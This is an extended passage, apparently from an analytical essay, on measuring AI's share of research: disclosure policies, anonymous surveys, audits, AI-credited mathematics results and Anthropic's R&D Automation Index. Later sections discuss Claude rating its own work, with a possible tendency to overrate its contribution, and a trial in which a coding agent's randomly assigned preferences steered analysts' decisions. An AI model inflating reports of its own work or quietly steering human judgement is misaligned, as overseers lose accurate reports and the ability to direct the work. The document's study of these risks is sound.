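That is a strong argument about integrity, because a reader who wants to check a result learns more from a rerun of the analysis than from a list of the chatbots used. But forecasters would learn almost nothing from the attestations. Every author would tick the box for responsibility, whether AI did none of the work or nearly all of it. An author whose agent chose the analysis couldn't honestly tick the box about judgement, and so would have to submit elsewhere or tick it anyway.

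Staiman would still keep one source of data, a short set of tick-boxes for categories of AI use. Authors would declare AI's role in study design, data cleaning, statistics and, under some conditions, code, but not in writing or generating ideas. Forecasters could do without data on writing, but without data on ideas they couldn't tell whether AI had begun to choose research questions, one of the last parts of research that people still mostly do themselves. Like a CRediT role, a tick also wouldn't show how much of the work AI did.

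Others would keep disclosure but protect authors who disclose. Li examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies. Only the publisher Wiley stated that AI use "is not grounds for rejection", in its advice to authors, not to reviewers. None of the ten offered an appeal for authors who believed a reviewer had penalised them for disclosing. Li wants reviewers' guidelines to forbid such penalties. A written rule is easy to add and might reassure authors, but it may not change how reviewers react, since Schilke and Reimann still found a loss of trust when they reworded the disclosure or made it compulsory.

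### Hiding the statement from reviewers

Hiding a disclosure from reviewers is a surer way to stop them from penalising it. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* suggests that conferences could still require the statement but keep it from AI reviewers. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* proposes hiding disclosures of language help during review. Wiley already does something similar, because authors put their disclosure in a cover letter that only editors see.

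In the invented example, hiding the statement would remove the 4 points for a lower chance of acceptance, but disclosing would still lose the author 3 points. That is more than the expected penalty of 1.5, so a purely self-interested author would stay silent. If the conference published only totals, not individual statements, it would also remove the 2 points for lost credit. That would leave 1 point for effort, which is less than the penalty, so the author would disclose.

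The main objection is that reviewers sometimes need to know what AI did. For example, they should check data differently if AI generated it. Authors could use the Methods section, which reviewers see, to describe any AI use that affects the validity of the results, and use a confidential form to report how much of the work people and AI each did. The form would give forecasters better data than today's public statements, but only if conferences released the totals.

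### Asking anonymously

Anonymous surveys remove the penalty for admitting to AI use and most of the other deterrents. Li cites a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers admitted they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and 47% said they would be willing to.

A survey meant to measure automation should ask about AI use at each stage of one particular paper, such as the respondent's most recent. This avoids confusing the number of researchers who use AI with the number of papers it was used for. The sample would still be skewed, because people with strong views on AI are more likely to respond. Respondents may also not know what their co-authors used.

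Some people won't trust a promise of anonymity. Randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965, protects them even if someone can link their answers to their names. Suppose a conference asks each lead author whether an agent ran most of the paper's experiments. Each author privately rolls a die. Those who roll a 1 answer yes, those who roll a 6 answer no, and everyone else answers truthfully. An author has a five in six chance of answering yes if an agent ran most of the experiments, and a one in six chance otherwise.

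Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, give the formula for recovering the true share:

true share = (share answering yes − 1/6) / (5/6 − 1/6)

If 40% answer yes, the true share is (0.400 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 35%. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes was honest or came from the die, but the protection is partial, because a yes raises the probability that the author used an agent from 35% to 73%. More forced answers would protect people better but add noise to the estimate.

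The noise makes the method less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. But if half of those who used an agent denied it, the direct question would give an estimate of about 17.5% instead of 35%, no matter how many people took part, so the less precise method would be much more useful. The method still requires people to follow the instructions. If one in ten answered no whatever the die showed, the estimate would fall to 29%.

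*Hidden Topics* (2026) describes the list experiment as building on randomised response. Respondents report only how many statements on a list apply to them. Half get a list of harmless statements, and the other half get the same list plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.10 and 2.45, about 35% of people have done the sensitive thing. Respondents don't need to roll a die, but the method needs a large sample to give a precise answer.

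Han and Hashimoto apply the same principle to watermarks. Their software uses a secret key to sort each complete response into "green" or "red". At one privacy setting, it keeps every green response but only 37% of red ones, and generates a new response whenever it rejects one. If half of ordinary text is green, about 73% of the AI responses it keeps will be green. A collection that is 60% green would then be about 43% AI text, though no single text would reveal much about its author. People would have less reason to disguise their AI use, which would make the totals more accurate. But a paper usually combines many edited responses, so the method would need adapting.

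### Auditing a sample of papers

The strongest check would be to choose papers at random and compare the authors' statements with the logs of the AI tools they used. In the invented example, auditing one paper in 50 would raise the chance of getting caught from 0.5% to 2.5%, if audits always detected the agent's use. The expected penalty would rise to 7.5, just above the loss of 7 from disclosing. If the conference also hid statements from reviewers, auditing one paper in 150 would be enough.

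An audit can also correct the totals. Suppose 1,200 out of 10,000 papers disclose that an agent ran the experiments. Auditors check a random 300 of the other 8,800 papers and find an agent in 60, or 20%. The best estimate is then that 1,760 papers used an agent without disclosing it. That brings the total to 2,960 papers, or 29.6%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The reporting rate is 1,200 divided by 2,960, or 41%. Repeating the audit every year would show whether a rise in disclosure came from more AI use or from more openness.

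Logs of AI use are often incomplete because researchers use several tools and accounts and may delete old sessions. They can also contain unpublished ideas or confidential data, so few authors would want to give them to a conference run by their competitors. Having an independent auditor review the logs and report only totals would ease this concern about confidentiality.

A harder problem is that the best audit for deterring authors from hiding AI use is different from the best audit for measuring it. If a paper can be retracted for not disclosing an agent, authors will disclose more often, but those who still hide one will have reason to delete their logs. If auditors promise not to punish anyone, authors will cooperate more with the audit but have less reason to disclose. The promise is probably better for measurement, because a forecaster can correct for authors who don't disclose but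 not for deleted logs.

### What older disclosure rules achieved

Authors have had to declare conflicts of interest for decades, and Glessmer (2025) notes that those declarations can backfire in the same way as AI disclosures. The declarations were hard to check until a US law made drug and device companies report their payments to doctors in a public database. Researchers who compared the database with published papers found that authors had left out many payments despite the requirement. Outsiders could now measure how much was missing.

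AI companies' usage data is the closest equivalent to the drug companies' records. It would show how much a laboratory used an agent, but not which paper the work was for.

Clinical trial registration was a clearer success. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that hadn't been entered in a public registry before the first patient enrolled, and registrations rose sharply within months. Editors could easily check for an entry, and researchers had to make it before they knew the results. A later US requirement to post trial results worked less well. Regulators rarely enforced it, and many results arrived late or not at all.

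Staiman concludes from earlier reforms such as preregistration that compliance follows "clarity, incentives, and trust". Trial registration supports the first two, but the incentive that worked was refusing to publish unregistered trials, whereas Staiman proposes badges and thanks for good disclosures. A machine-learning conference could adopt a similar rule and reject papers whose authors hadn't deposited their agents' logs with an independent archive as the work went on. The conference would only need to check that a deposit existed, and auditors could open a random sample later.

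## Counting AI's results in mathematics and other sciences

Researchers have reasons to hide AI's help in ordinary papers. But when an AI company's model settles a famous problem, the company has reasons to advertise it, so it announces the result and names the model. Forecasters could therefore count the results that people publicly credit to AI instead of relying on disclosure statements.

Mathematics suits this approach better than any other field. Mathematicians publish lists of open problems, so a forecaster can choose a list before AI starts on it. Once someone has translated a proof into a formal language, software such as Lean can check every logical step. Most sciences have nothing similar, and researchers judge one another's work qualitatively. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that in fields that do have a single number to track, results are usually easy to check.

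### The Erdős problems

The best-documented list consists of the many questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which range from easy to extremely hard. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website and marks each as open or solved. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, started a public page that tracks AI's contributions to them.

Tao's page separates problems that AI solved, alone or with people, from those where AI found an existing solution in the literature or translated a known proof into Lean. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October, mostly by searching the literature. Two mathematicians, one of them on leave at OpenAI, had used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine problems and partial solutions to 11 more. Finding a lost paper is useful research,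 but counting all 100 problems as new discoveries would badly overstate what AI could do.

"Open" on Bloom's site means only that nobody has told him of a solution. Google DeepMind's AI solved a problem posed in 1980 that turned out to be nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Erdős also stated some problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. An AI system can "solve" a badly worded problem through a loophole.

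It is also hard to know how fast people were solving these problems before they used AI. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom's site changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. *How much has discovery accelerated?* tried to date the solutions from the papers that Bloom cites, although Bloom warns against doing so. The resulting series rises in 2026, when AI solutions multiplied, but it also has an unexplained rise in 2024.

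### Grading autonomy and novelty separately

A plain count gives equal weight to a trivial problem that AI solved alone and a major theorem to which it contributed one step. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose grading each result on two scales. The autonomy scale has three grades: primarily human, human-AI collaboration and essentially autonomous. The novelty scale has five levels, numbered 0 to 4: negligible, minor, publishable, major and landmark breakthrough.

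The researchers applied the scales to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes a solution, checks it and revises it until the solution passes the agent's own verifier or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. Aletheia attempted 700 open Erdős problems and solved four autonomously. The researchers placed three at Level 0 and one at Level 1. None of the AI-assisted results in the paper reached Level 3. These low grades are fairly credible because developers might be expected to grade their own system generously.

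People can still do part of the work on a project whose result is graded "essentially autonomous". Aletheia's most impressive result was a formula for eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry. Feng and two other mathematicians had worked out some cases but not the general formula. When an earlier model found a proof of one case that they preferred to their own, they decided to give Aletheia the general problem. Aletheia produced all the mathematics in the resulting paper without human help, using techniques from a field the three didn't know. A person wrote the final text, because the team believes that only people should be authors. Judging the paper by its byline would therefore miss AI's contribution entirely, while judging it by the autonomy grade would leave out the human work of choosing the question and writing the paper.

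Feng and colleagues also propose "human-AI interaction cards" that document how people and AI worked together on a result. Such cards would help with the eigenweights paper, since they could show where the question came from.

### Counting famous problems

To tell whether AI is changing mathematics as a whole, a forecaster needs a list of problems that wasn't chosen with AI in mind. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. The previous record for a full year was four, but 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

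The ranking follows a fixed rule, so a company can't improve its score by solving obscure problems. But it favours fame over difficulty, and famous problems probably attract more than their share of AI effort. The jump is so large that small errors don't matter. Even if half of the 32 were mistakes or purely human work, the remaining 16 in six months would be eight times the old record rate.

The count is much less informative about AI's share of the work, because djbinder groups problems that AI solved with those that people solved with heavy AI assistance. The most famous recent case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. djbinder credits its proof, on 20 November 2026, to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, "working with internal Claude models". That proof counts as an AI result if any substantial AI role qualifies, but if only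 autonomous results qualify, whether it counts depends on what Alpöge did.

For another list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compared the importance of problems in pairs, and a statistical model turned their judgements into a ranking. The same families of models are now solving the problems, so any bias in their judgements could make their achievements look more important than they are. ProofAtlas describes the list as a model-based assessment rather than an expert consensus.

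The unit matters as much as the list. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give figures from which one could report any of these totals:

| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Papers | 722 |
| Open problems with at least some progress | 372 |
| Problems solved in full | About 234 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | About 156 |
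| Results on the ProofAtlas list | 90 |
| Results with published prompts | 10 |

Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research at this level. The withdrawals hardly change the total, but they are a reason to wait a few weeks before counting.

### How developers describe the division of labour

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) is fairly specific about who did what in an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that August, three months before Alpöge's proof. A staff member asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a particular function. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros behave as the hypothesis predicts, up from 41.6%. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the resulting paper and wrote a shorter version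 for experts, Claude produced a formal proof, and two outside specialists examined the work. The staff member who wrote the prompt wasn't a mathematician, so the prompt is unlikely to have contained the key idea.

In October, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT asks whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once, and most computer scientists had expected solving it to take exponential time. Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. This claim is easier to check against logs than a general statement that AI "discovered" something, because it includes a date and a specific piece of work. But the word "core" leaves it unclear how people and AI divided the rest of the paper.

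The five-page paper that Anthropic posted on 2 December names Claude as its author. It settles the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude's counterexample proves that the answer is no. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an internal research model did the mathematics, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

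Within two weeks, one company's staff and models produced two proofs, one under a person's name and one under Claude's. The difference may accurately reflect who did the work, but readers can't tell from the names alone what Alpöge contributed that the people who worked on the December paper didn't.

### Why the credit may be too generous

Crediting a model with a theorem advertises the model, so when people and AI both contributed, an AI company gains by describing the AI's part in detail and the people's part briefly. University mathematicians may do the opposite, since journals don't accept AI authors and many researchers fear the stigma of using AI. If a forecaster adds up the credit as each group reports it, AI will appear to do more of the work at AI companies than at universities, even where it does the same amount.

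Counts of AI's results can easily leave out the human work around a proof. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), about problems in a branch of analysis, reports that even when proofs came essentially from a model, people selected or formulated some of the problems, ran the search, identified the outputs worth checking, verified the mathematics, judged its significance, edited the text and fixed small mistakes. The same final proof can involve very different amounts of human work, depending on how the right output is picked. If a model produces 50 plausible arguments and a specialist spots the one that works, the specialist has supplied part of the discovery, but if Lean rejects the other 49, that step takes hardly any human judgement.

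A short prompt is reasonable evidence that nobody gave the model the answer. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes almost all of the 372 October results to a single agent working from a single prompt. But OpenAI says its standard procedure didn't produce perhaps the most important result in the release, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The way AI reached the typical result may therefore tell us little about how it reached the most valuable ones.

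Checking a proof doesn't show how much an AI contributed to it. Go Check Yourself rebuilt Anthropic's December proof from scratch, ran it through three independent checkers and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem. The last step matters because Lean can certify a valid proof of the wrong statement, and Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet made this comparison for OpenAI's October results. The checks on Anthropic's proof show that the theorem is true and answers the right question, but they would have given the same results if a person had found the proof and credited it to Claude.

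Having a model repeat the discovery gives better evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that after OpenAI announced ten earlier results, Alpöge said the public Claude Fable model had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Alpöge works for an OpenAI competitor, and nobody has published a like-for-like comparison. But if a model can find a proof again without help, people probably weren't essential to finding it the first time. A failure to reproduce a proof is harder to interpret, because the first success may have been lucky.

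### Failed attempts and fixed lists

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls its ten results "a selection". thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. Understanding AI guesses that the model solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried.

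OpenAI said in October that the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, or 6% for problems solved in full. Leech and colleagues contrast this with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, so the rate probably depends heavily on which problems a company chooses and how long it lets the model work on them. Leech and colleagues also estimate, very roughly, that the average computing cost of each result was $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result, including failures, was about 11 times higher.

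| Problems | AI system | Attempted | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems, early 2026 | Aletheia | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| FrontierMath open problems, August 2026 | Any | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| OpenAI's October 2026 list | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 4,000 | About 234 in full | 6% |
| First Proof, second batch, June 2026 | Any of four | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The problems differ too much for these rates to form a trend. First Proof uses research problems that its organisers have already solved but not published, so each has a proof within reach of a human expert. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the second batch. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of the four systems, but no single system necessarily solved all seven.

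A fixed list of problems also doesn't guarantee that AI worked alone. OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems in the first batch and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes those attempts as a "chaotic sprint" in which people prompted the model in ways that broke the rules.

The best record would start with a list of problems that someone outside the company posts in advance. The company would then publish every attempt, including the failures, with how much computing it used and a complete, time-stamped log of what people and AI did, because summaries aren't enough. OpenAI published prompts and condensed accounts of the model's attempts for only ten of its October results. Even public logs can be miscounted. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's repository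 for Aletheia contains two outputs that Aletheia didn't produce. The repository labels them, but counting the files automatically would credit Aletheia with both.

The number of problems AI solves measures its contribution to mathematics, while its success rate is more useful for predicting how it will do on problems it hasn't tried. Suppose a company uses AI to solve 10 of 100 problems one year and 40 of 4,000 the next. The AI's contribution has quadrupled, even though its success rate has fallen from 10% to 1%. A forecaster can estimate AI's share of discovery from the number of results produced by people and by AI, but comparing their abilities would also require knowing how many people had tried each problem and failed, which nobody records.

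### Counts outside mathematics

In most sciences, the closest equivalent to a proof checker is peer review, which establishes much less. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose paper got through review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The system had come up with the idea, done the experiments and written the text itself. Sakana AI, the Japanese company that built the system, submitted three AI-written papers to the workshop in 2025, and reviewers accepted one. The company had chosen those three from a larger number of drafts, so one in three overstates the system's success rate, and workshops accept a far larger share of submissions than the main conference. The result shows that AI could take one modest project from idea to paper, but not how often it could do so or whether the finding was valuable.

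*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a better test, from physics. Von Hippel, a physicist turned science writer, challenged AI companies to do a calculation from his old field that he expected to be computationally hard. Claude did it about a month later. Because von Hippel chose the problem in advance, Anthropic couldn't have picked it to suit Claude. But Anthropic published his account on its website, and a company has less reason to publicise a challenge that its model fails.

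Software security has a long public record of discoveries, which shows that credit given to AI can overstate or understate its role. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found that 15 of the 36 vulnerabilities disclosed in the cURL project in the first half of 2026 carried some mark of AI. For 14 of those 15, the mark was that the finder worked for an AI security company, which doesn't prove that AI found the flaw. Microsoft disclosed vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate, yet only 1.3% carried an AI mark. AI may have found many more without getting credit, or the rise may have other causes. When credit is this unreliable, the total number of discoveries is a safer guide than the number credited to AI, although it can't separate AI's work from people's.

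### Famous results and routine research

Public lists of open problems attract AI effort. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field" and says that trying to solve a listed problem now takes little more than pasting it into an AI model, adding a few words of encouragement and waiting an hour or two. AI is therefore likely to solve listed problems sooner than equally hard questions that nobody has written down, and a count based on lists will overstate AI's share of mathematics as a whole.

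A count of solved problems leaves out much of a mathematician's work. Collas (2026) argues that theorems and proofs are only the "countable part of mathematics", a residue of the work whose real product is human understanding. Even for someone who cares only about theorems, the count omits the earlier work of finding good definitions and deciding which questions are worth asking.

The gap between counted results and AI's actual contribution is even wider in AI research. There is no public list of open problems in making models cheaper to train, and much of the work is secret or too routine to announce. AI could therefore take over nearly all of it without adding to any count of results. A count could also rise because AI proved an impressive theorem, even if people still ran every experiment in AI research.

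The closest public equivalent is probably the nanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. By August 2026, the organisers had credited AI with five improvements, which together made up a fairly small share of the overall speed-up. But progress became steadier from September 2025, and *How much has discovery accelerated?* raises the possibility that contestants were using AI without saying so.

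## Rating how much of AI research is done by AI

Most work in AI research never leads to a result that anyone would add to a public count. Rating tasks can include this work. Raters list the tasks that make up the research, judge how much of each one AI does, and update their ratings as AI improves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published such a list in June 2026. Three months later, Anthropic published ratings of its own research and development.

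### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks. For American jobs, they take the tasks from O*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations. Epoch AI found O*NET too coarse for AI research. The nearest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything an AI researcher does. If AI took over all of a company's debugging but none of its choices about what to study, a single rating for that task couldn't show which work AI had taken over.

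Epoch AI's own list has more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each category has inputs and outputs. For "run", the inputs might be a finished benchmark and the software around it, and the output a set of results. This category has three parts: monitoring experiments and training runs, keeping large computing clusters working, and keeping the models that customers use stable. Each part is divided into individual tasks, such as catching problems while a run is in progress.

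*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, an earlier Epoch AI study, also has six areas, but it includes one for studying other people's work and none for building. Yet the researchers it interviewed all focused on software engineering when they predicted what AI would automate. A separate category for building makes it easier to see whether AI is spreading beyond software engineering.

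Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It also divided work that needs research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, into finer tasks, because people disagree about how well AI can do it. This makes it easier to notice when AI starts making such decisions, but it distorts the share of tasks that AI leads. Suppose AI leads 15 of 60 tasks, or 25%. Splitting ten judgement tasks that AI doesn't lead in two would make it 15 of 70, or 21%, even though AI does as much as before.

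### The scale from 0 to 5

Epoch AI gave each task an automation level, based on its own view of what current AI systems do.

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as they did before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
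| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and fit the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

The levels describe how a person and an AI worked together, so a rater can't determine them from the finished product. In the invented paper on near-duplicate documents, the agent's coding was at Level 4 because Lind gave it a plan and stepped in only occasionally. If Lind had directed the writing of each function and joined the functions together, the same code would have been at Level 3.

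Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and expects others to improve on them. It also suggests that researchers could use the task list to report how much uplift they get on each task, and that companies could use it to sort their logs of AI use.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's index is one of three measurements the company published in September 2026. The other two cover how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the measurements came out days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic described its methods so that other companies could produce the same figures.

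The index's levels match Epoch AI's in name and number. An index of this kind takes a body of research work, rates each piece, gives each a weight and adds up the weights at each level. The headline figure is then:

share led by AI = weight of the work rated 4 or 5 / weight of all the rated work

In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's research work was at Level 4. More than 90% was at Level 3 or above and none was at Level 5, so at least 64% was at Level 3. This means that in most of Anthropic's research, AI did large parts of the work while people still directed it closely.

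Chan, Winter and colleagues give a starting figure of 1% for March, while others give under 1% for February. Both may be correct, and the rise to 26% is about 25 percentage points either way. Describing the rise as a multiple would be misleading, because a rise from 1% is 26-fold while a rise from 0.5% would be 52-fold.

Epoch AI's scale also applies "leads" to individual tasks, so the 26% doesn't mean that Claude was directing a quarter of Anthropic's research. An agent can lead the repair of a crashed training run even if people chose the run, the model and the question behind it. Choosing a research direction is a separate task, and could stay at Level 2 while AI led dozens of others. Wheatley, by contrast, describes the stage at which "AI leads" as one where it makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

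EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) describes the 26% as a share of "measured work". This qualification is important for any such index because code and agent sessions leave records that are easy to rate, while discussions at a whiteboard usually don't. If measured work were 70% of the total, AI's share of all work would be about 18% if it led none of the rest and 48% if it led all of it. The low end is more plausible, because unrecorded work is mostly people talking to one another.

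### How the weights change the answer

Suppose an AI team does three tasks. AI leads the writing of experiment code (Level 4), collaborates on monitoring training runs (Level 3) and assists with choosing the next experiment (Level 2).

Without AI, the team would spend 60 hours a week on code, 20 on monitoring and 20 on choosing experiments. With AI, people spend 10, 15 and 25 hours on these tasks. The AI uses 80% of its tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, on code. The team's leader considers choosing experiments more important than the other two tasks combined.

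| Weight based on | Code | Monitoring | Choosing | Share led by AI | Share if monitoring rises to Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed without AI | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Hours people spend now | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Tokens | 80% | 15% | 5% | 80% | 95% |
| Importance | 30% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 40% |

With identical ratings, AI leads anywhere from 20% to 80% of the work.

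Weighting tasks by the hours people now spend on them makes a task count less the more AI speeds it up. If people stopped spending any time on code, coding would have zero weight and add nothing to the share led by AI, even though AI did all of it. Weighting by the hours the work would need without AI avoids this problem, but those hours have to be estimated, which gets harder as fewer people remember doing the work unaided. Tokens are easy to count, but an agent can use a lot of them in a day without making progress. Weighting by importance comes closest to measuring what forecasters want to know, but importance weights are also the easiest to adjust to get a desired result.

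Counting the hours agents work would produce a still higher figure. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. By that measure, AI did six-sevenths (86%) of the company's work in the same month that Claude led 26% of its research. The two figures cover different groups of people, but most of the gap arises because work an agent does under close direction counts toward the 86% but not the 26%.

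The last column of the table shows how much a single rating can matter. If the team stops approving each restart of a failed training run and lets the agent decide, monitoring rises from Level 3 to Level 4. Weighted by the hours people spend now, AI's share rises from 20% to 50%, while the average level rises only from 2.7 to 3.0. A manager's decision to trust the agent could cause this change even if the agent hadn't improved.

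### Why a cut-off can produce a leap

A cut-off can have the same effect across a whole company. Suppose each task has an underlying degree of automation, which raters round to the nearest whole level. These degrees follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level, and their average rises in two equal steps.

| Average level | Level 3 or above | Level 4 or above | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
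| 2.34 | 37% | 1% | 0% |
| 3.18 | 91% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 4.02 | 99.9% | 85% | 17% |

The first two rows come close to Anthropic's published figures: the share led by AI rises from 1% to 26%, more than 90% is at Level 3 or above by August, and almost nothing is at Level 5. An average rise of less than one level could therefore account for the whole change, although the bell curve is invented and doesn't show what happened at Anthropic.

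In this example, the second step is no larger than the first, but it raises the share led by AI by 59 points, compared with 25 for the first. The share at Level 3 or above instead rises by 54 points and then by 9, so the apparent timing of the breakthrough depends on the cut-off. If a company published the full distribution every month, readers could see whether work was piling up just below Level 4, which would be an early warning of a jump.

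Forecasters are already extrapolating the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data and got Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in March and 26% in August reaches 50% in January 2027 and 90% that September. A logistic curve through the same points, the S-shape that the spread of a new technology often follows, reaches 50% around the start of October 2026 and 90% in January 2027. Both projections assume that the remaining tasks are much like the ones AI already leads, which is doubtful if people have kept the hardest judgements for themselves. Todd's dates may turn out to be right, but the rise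 so far is weak evidence for them.

### When Claude rates Claude's work

Claude reportedly does most of the rating for Anthropic's index. A model suits this work because no team of people could read the records of thousands of agent sessions every month, and a model can apply the same instructions to all of them. The record Claude reads may be a bigger source of error than any tendency to overrate its own contribution.

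Any rater, human or AI, who sees only the log can misjudge how much the AI contributed. Suppose a researcher spends an afternoon working out an experiment on paper and then types three lines of instructions. The log contains a high-level request followed by hours of work by the agent, so the rater would mistake it for Level 4. Raters can also underestimate the AI's contribution. A researcher who interrupts an agent twenty times to ask about its progress may look like a close supervisor even if they changed nothing.

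Even a modest bias would affect the headline. Suppose exactly 90% of the work is at Level 3 or 4, and the rater wrongly promotes one in ten of the Level 3 tasks but makes no other errors. If *x* is the share AI really leads, then:

0.26 = x + 0.1 × (0.90 − x)

This gives an *x* of 0.19, so a true share of 19% would appear as 26%.

The low figure from early 2026 is some reassurance, because if Claude routinely overrated its own work as Level 4, the share would probably have been well above 1% even then. But a rater is most likely to make mistakes on work close to the boundary, and there was probably much less of that work then. Part of the rise could also come from a change of rater, if a newer version of Claude rated the August work and was slightly more generous. An easy fix is to have one version rate old and new work together, without seeing the dates.

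People could also rate a sample of the same tasks, but simple agreement rates would make the result look better than it was. Suppose 26% of tasks are at Level 4, 65% at Level 3 and 9% lower down, at Level 2. Two raters who assigned levels at random in those proportions would still agree on 0.26² + 0.65² + 0.09² of the tasks, or about 50%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

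With 80% agreement, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Disagreements between Levels 3 and 4 affect the headline figure far more than the rest, so a validation study should report them separately. It should also include the researchers who did the work, since they know what happened away from the screen, though they may want to protect their share of the credit.

Raters from outside the company would be better still. Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data, although it redacted most of the evidence central to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

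### Who is really making the decisions

The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 depends on whether people still make the decisions, which can be hard to establish. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly picked which option the agent would favour wherever more than one choice was reasonable, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

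If there were two equally attractive options at each point, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. To match it 86% of the time, analysts would have had to follow it in 72% of cases and choose independently in the other 28%. The options were assigned at random, so the agent can't simply have had better arguments.

Such a session could reasonably be rated Level 3, because the analyst approved every decision, or closer to Level 4, because the agent's preference settled most of them. Deferring wasn't necessarily careless, since either choice was defensible and thinking longer takes time. Researchers might also defer less on their own projects. Even so, the trial suggests that work rated Level 3 may include a good deal of research that AI is steering. This bias would make Anthropic's 26% too low, whereas unrecorded human planning would make it too high, and nobody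 knows which effect is larger.

### When the list goes out of date

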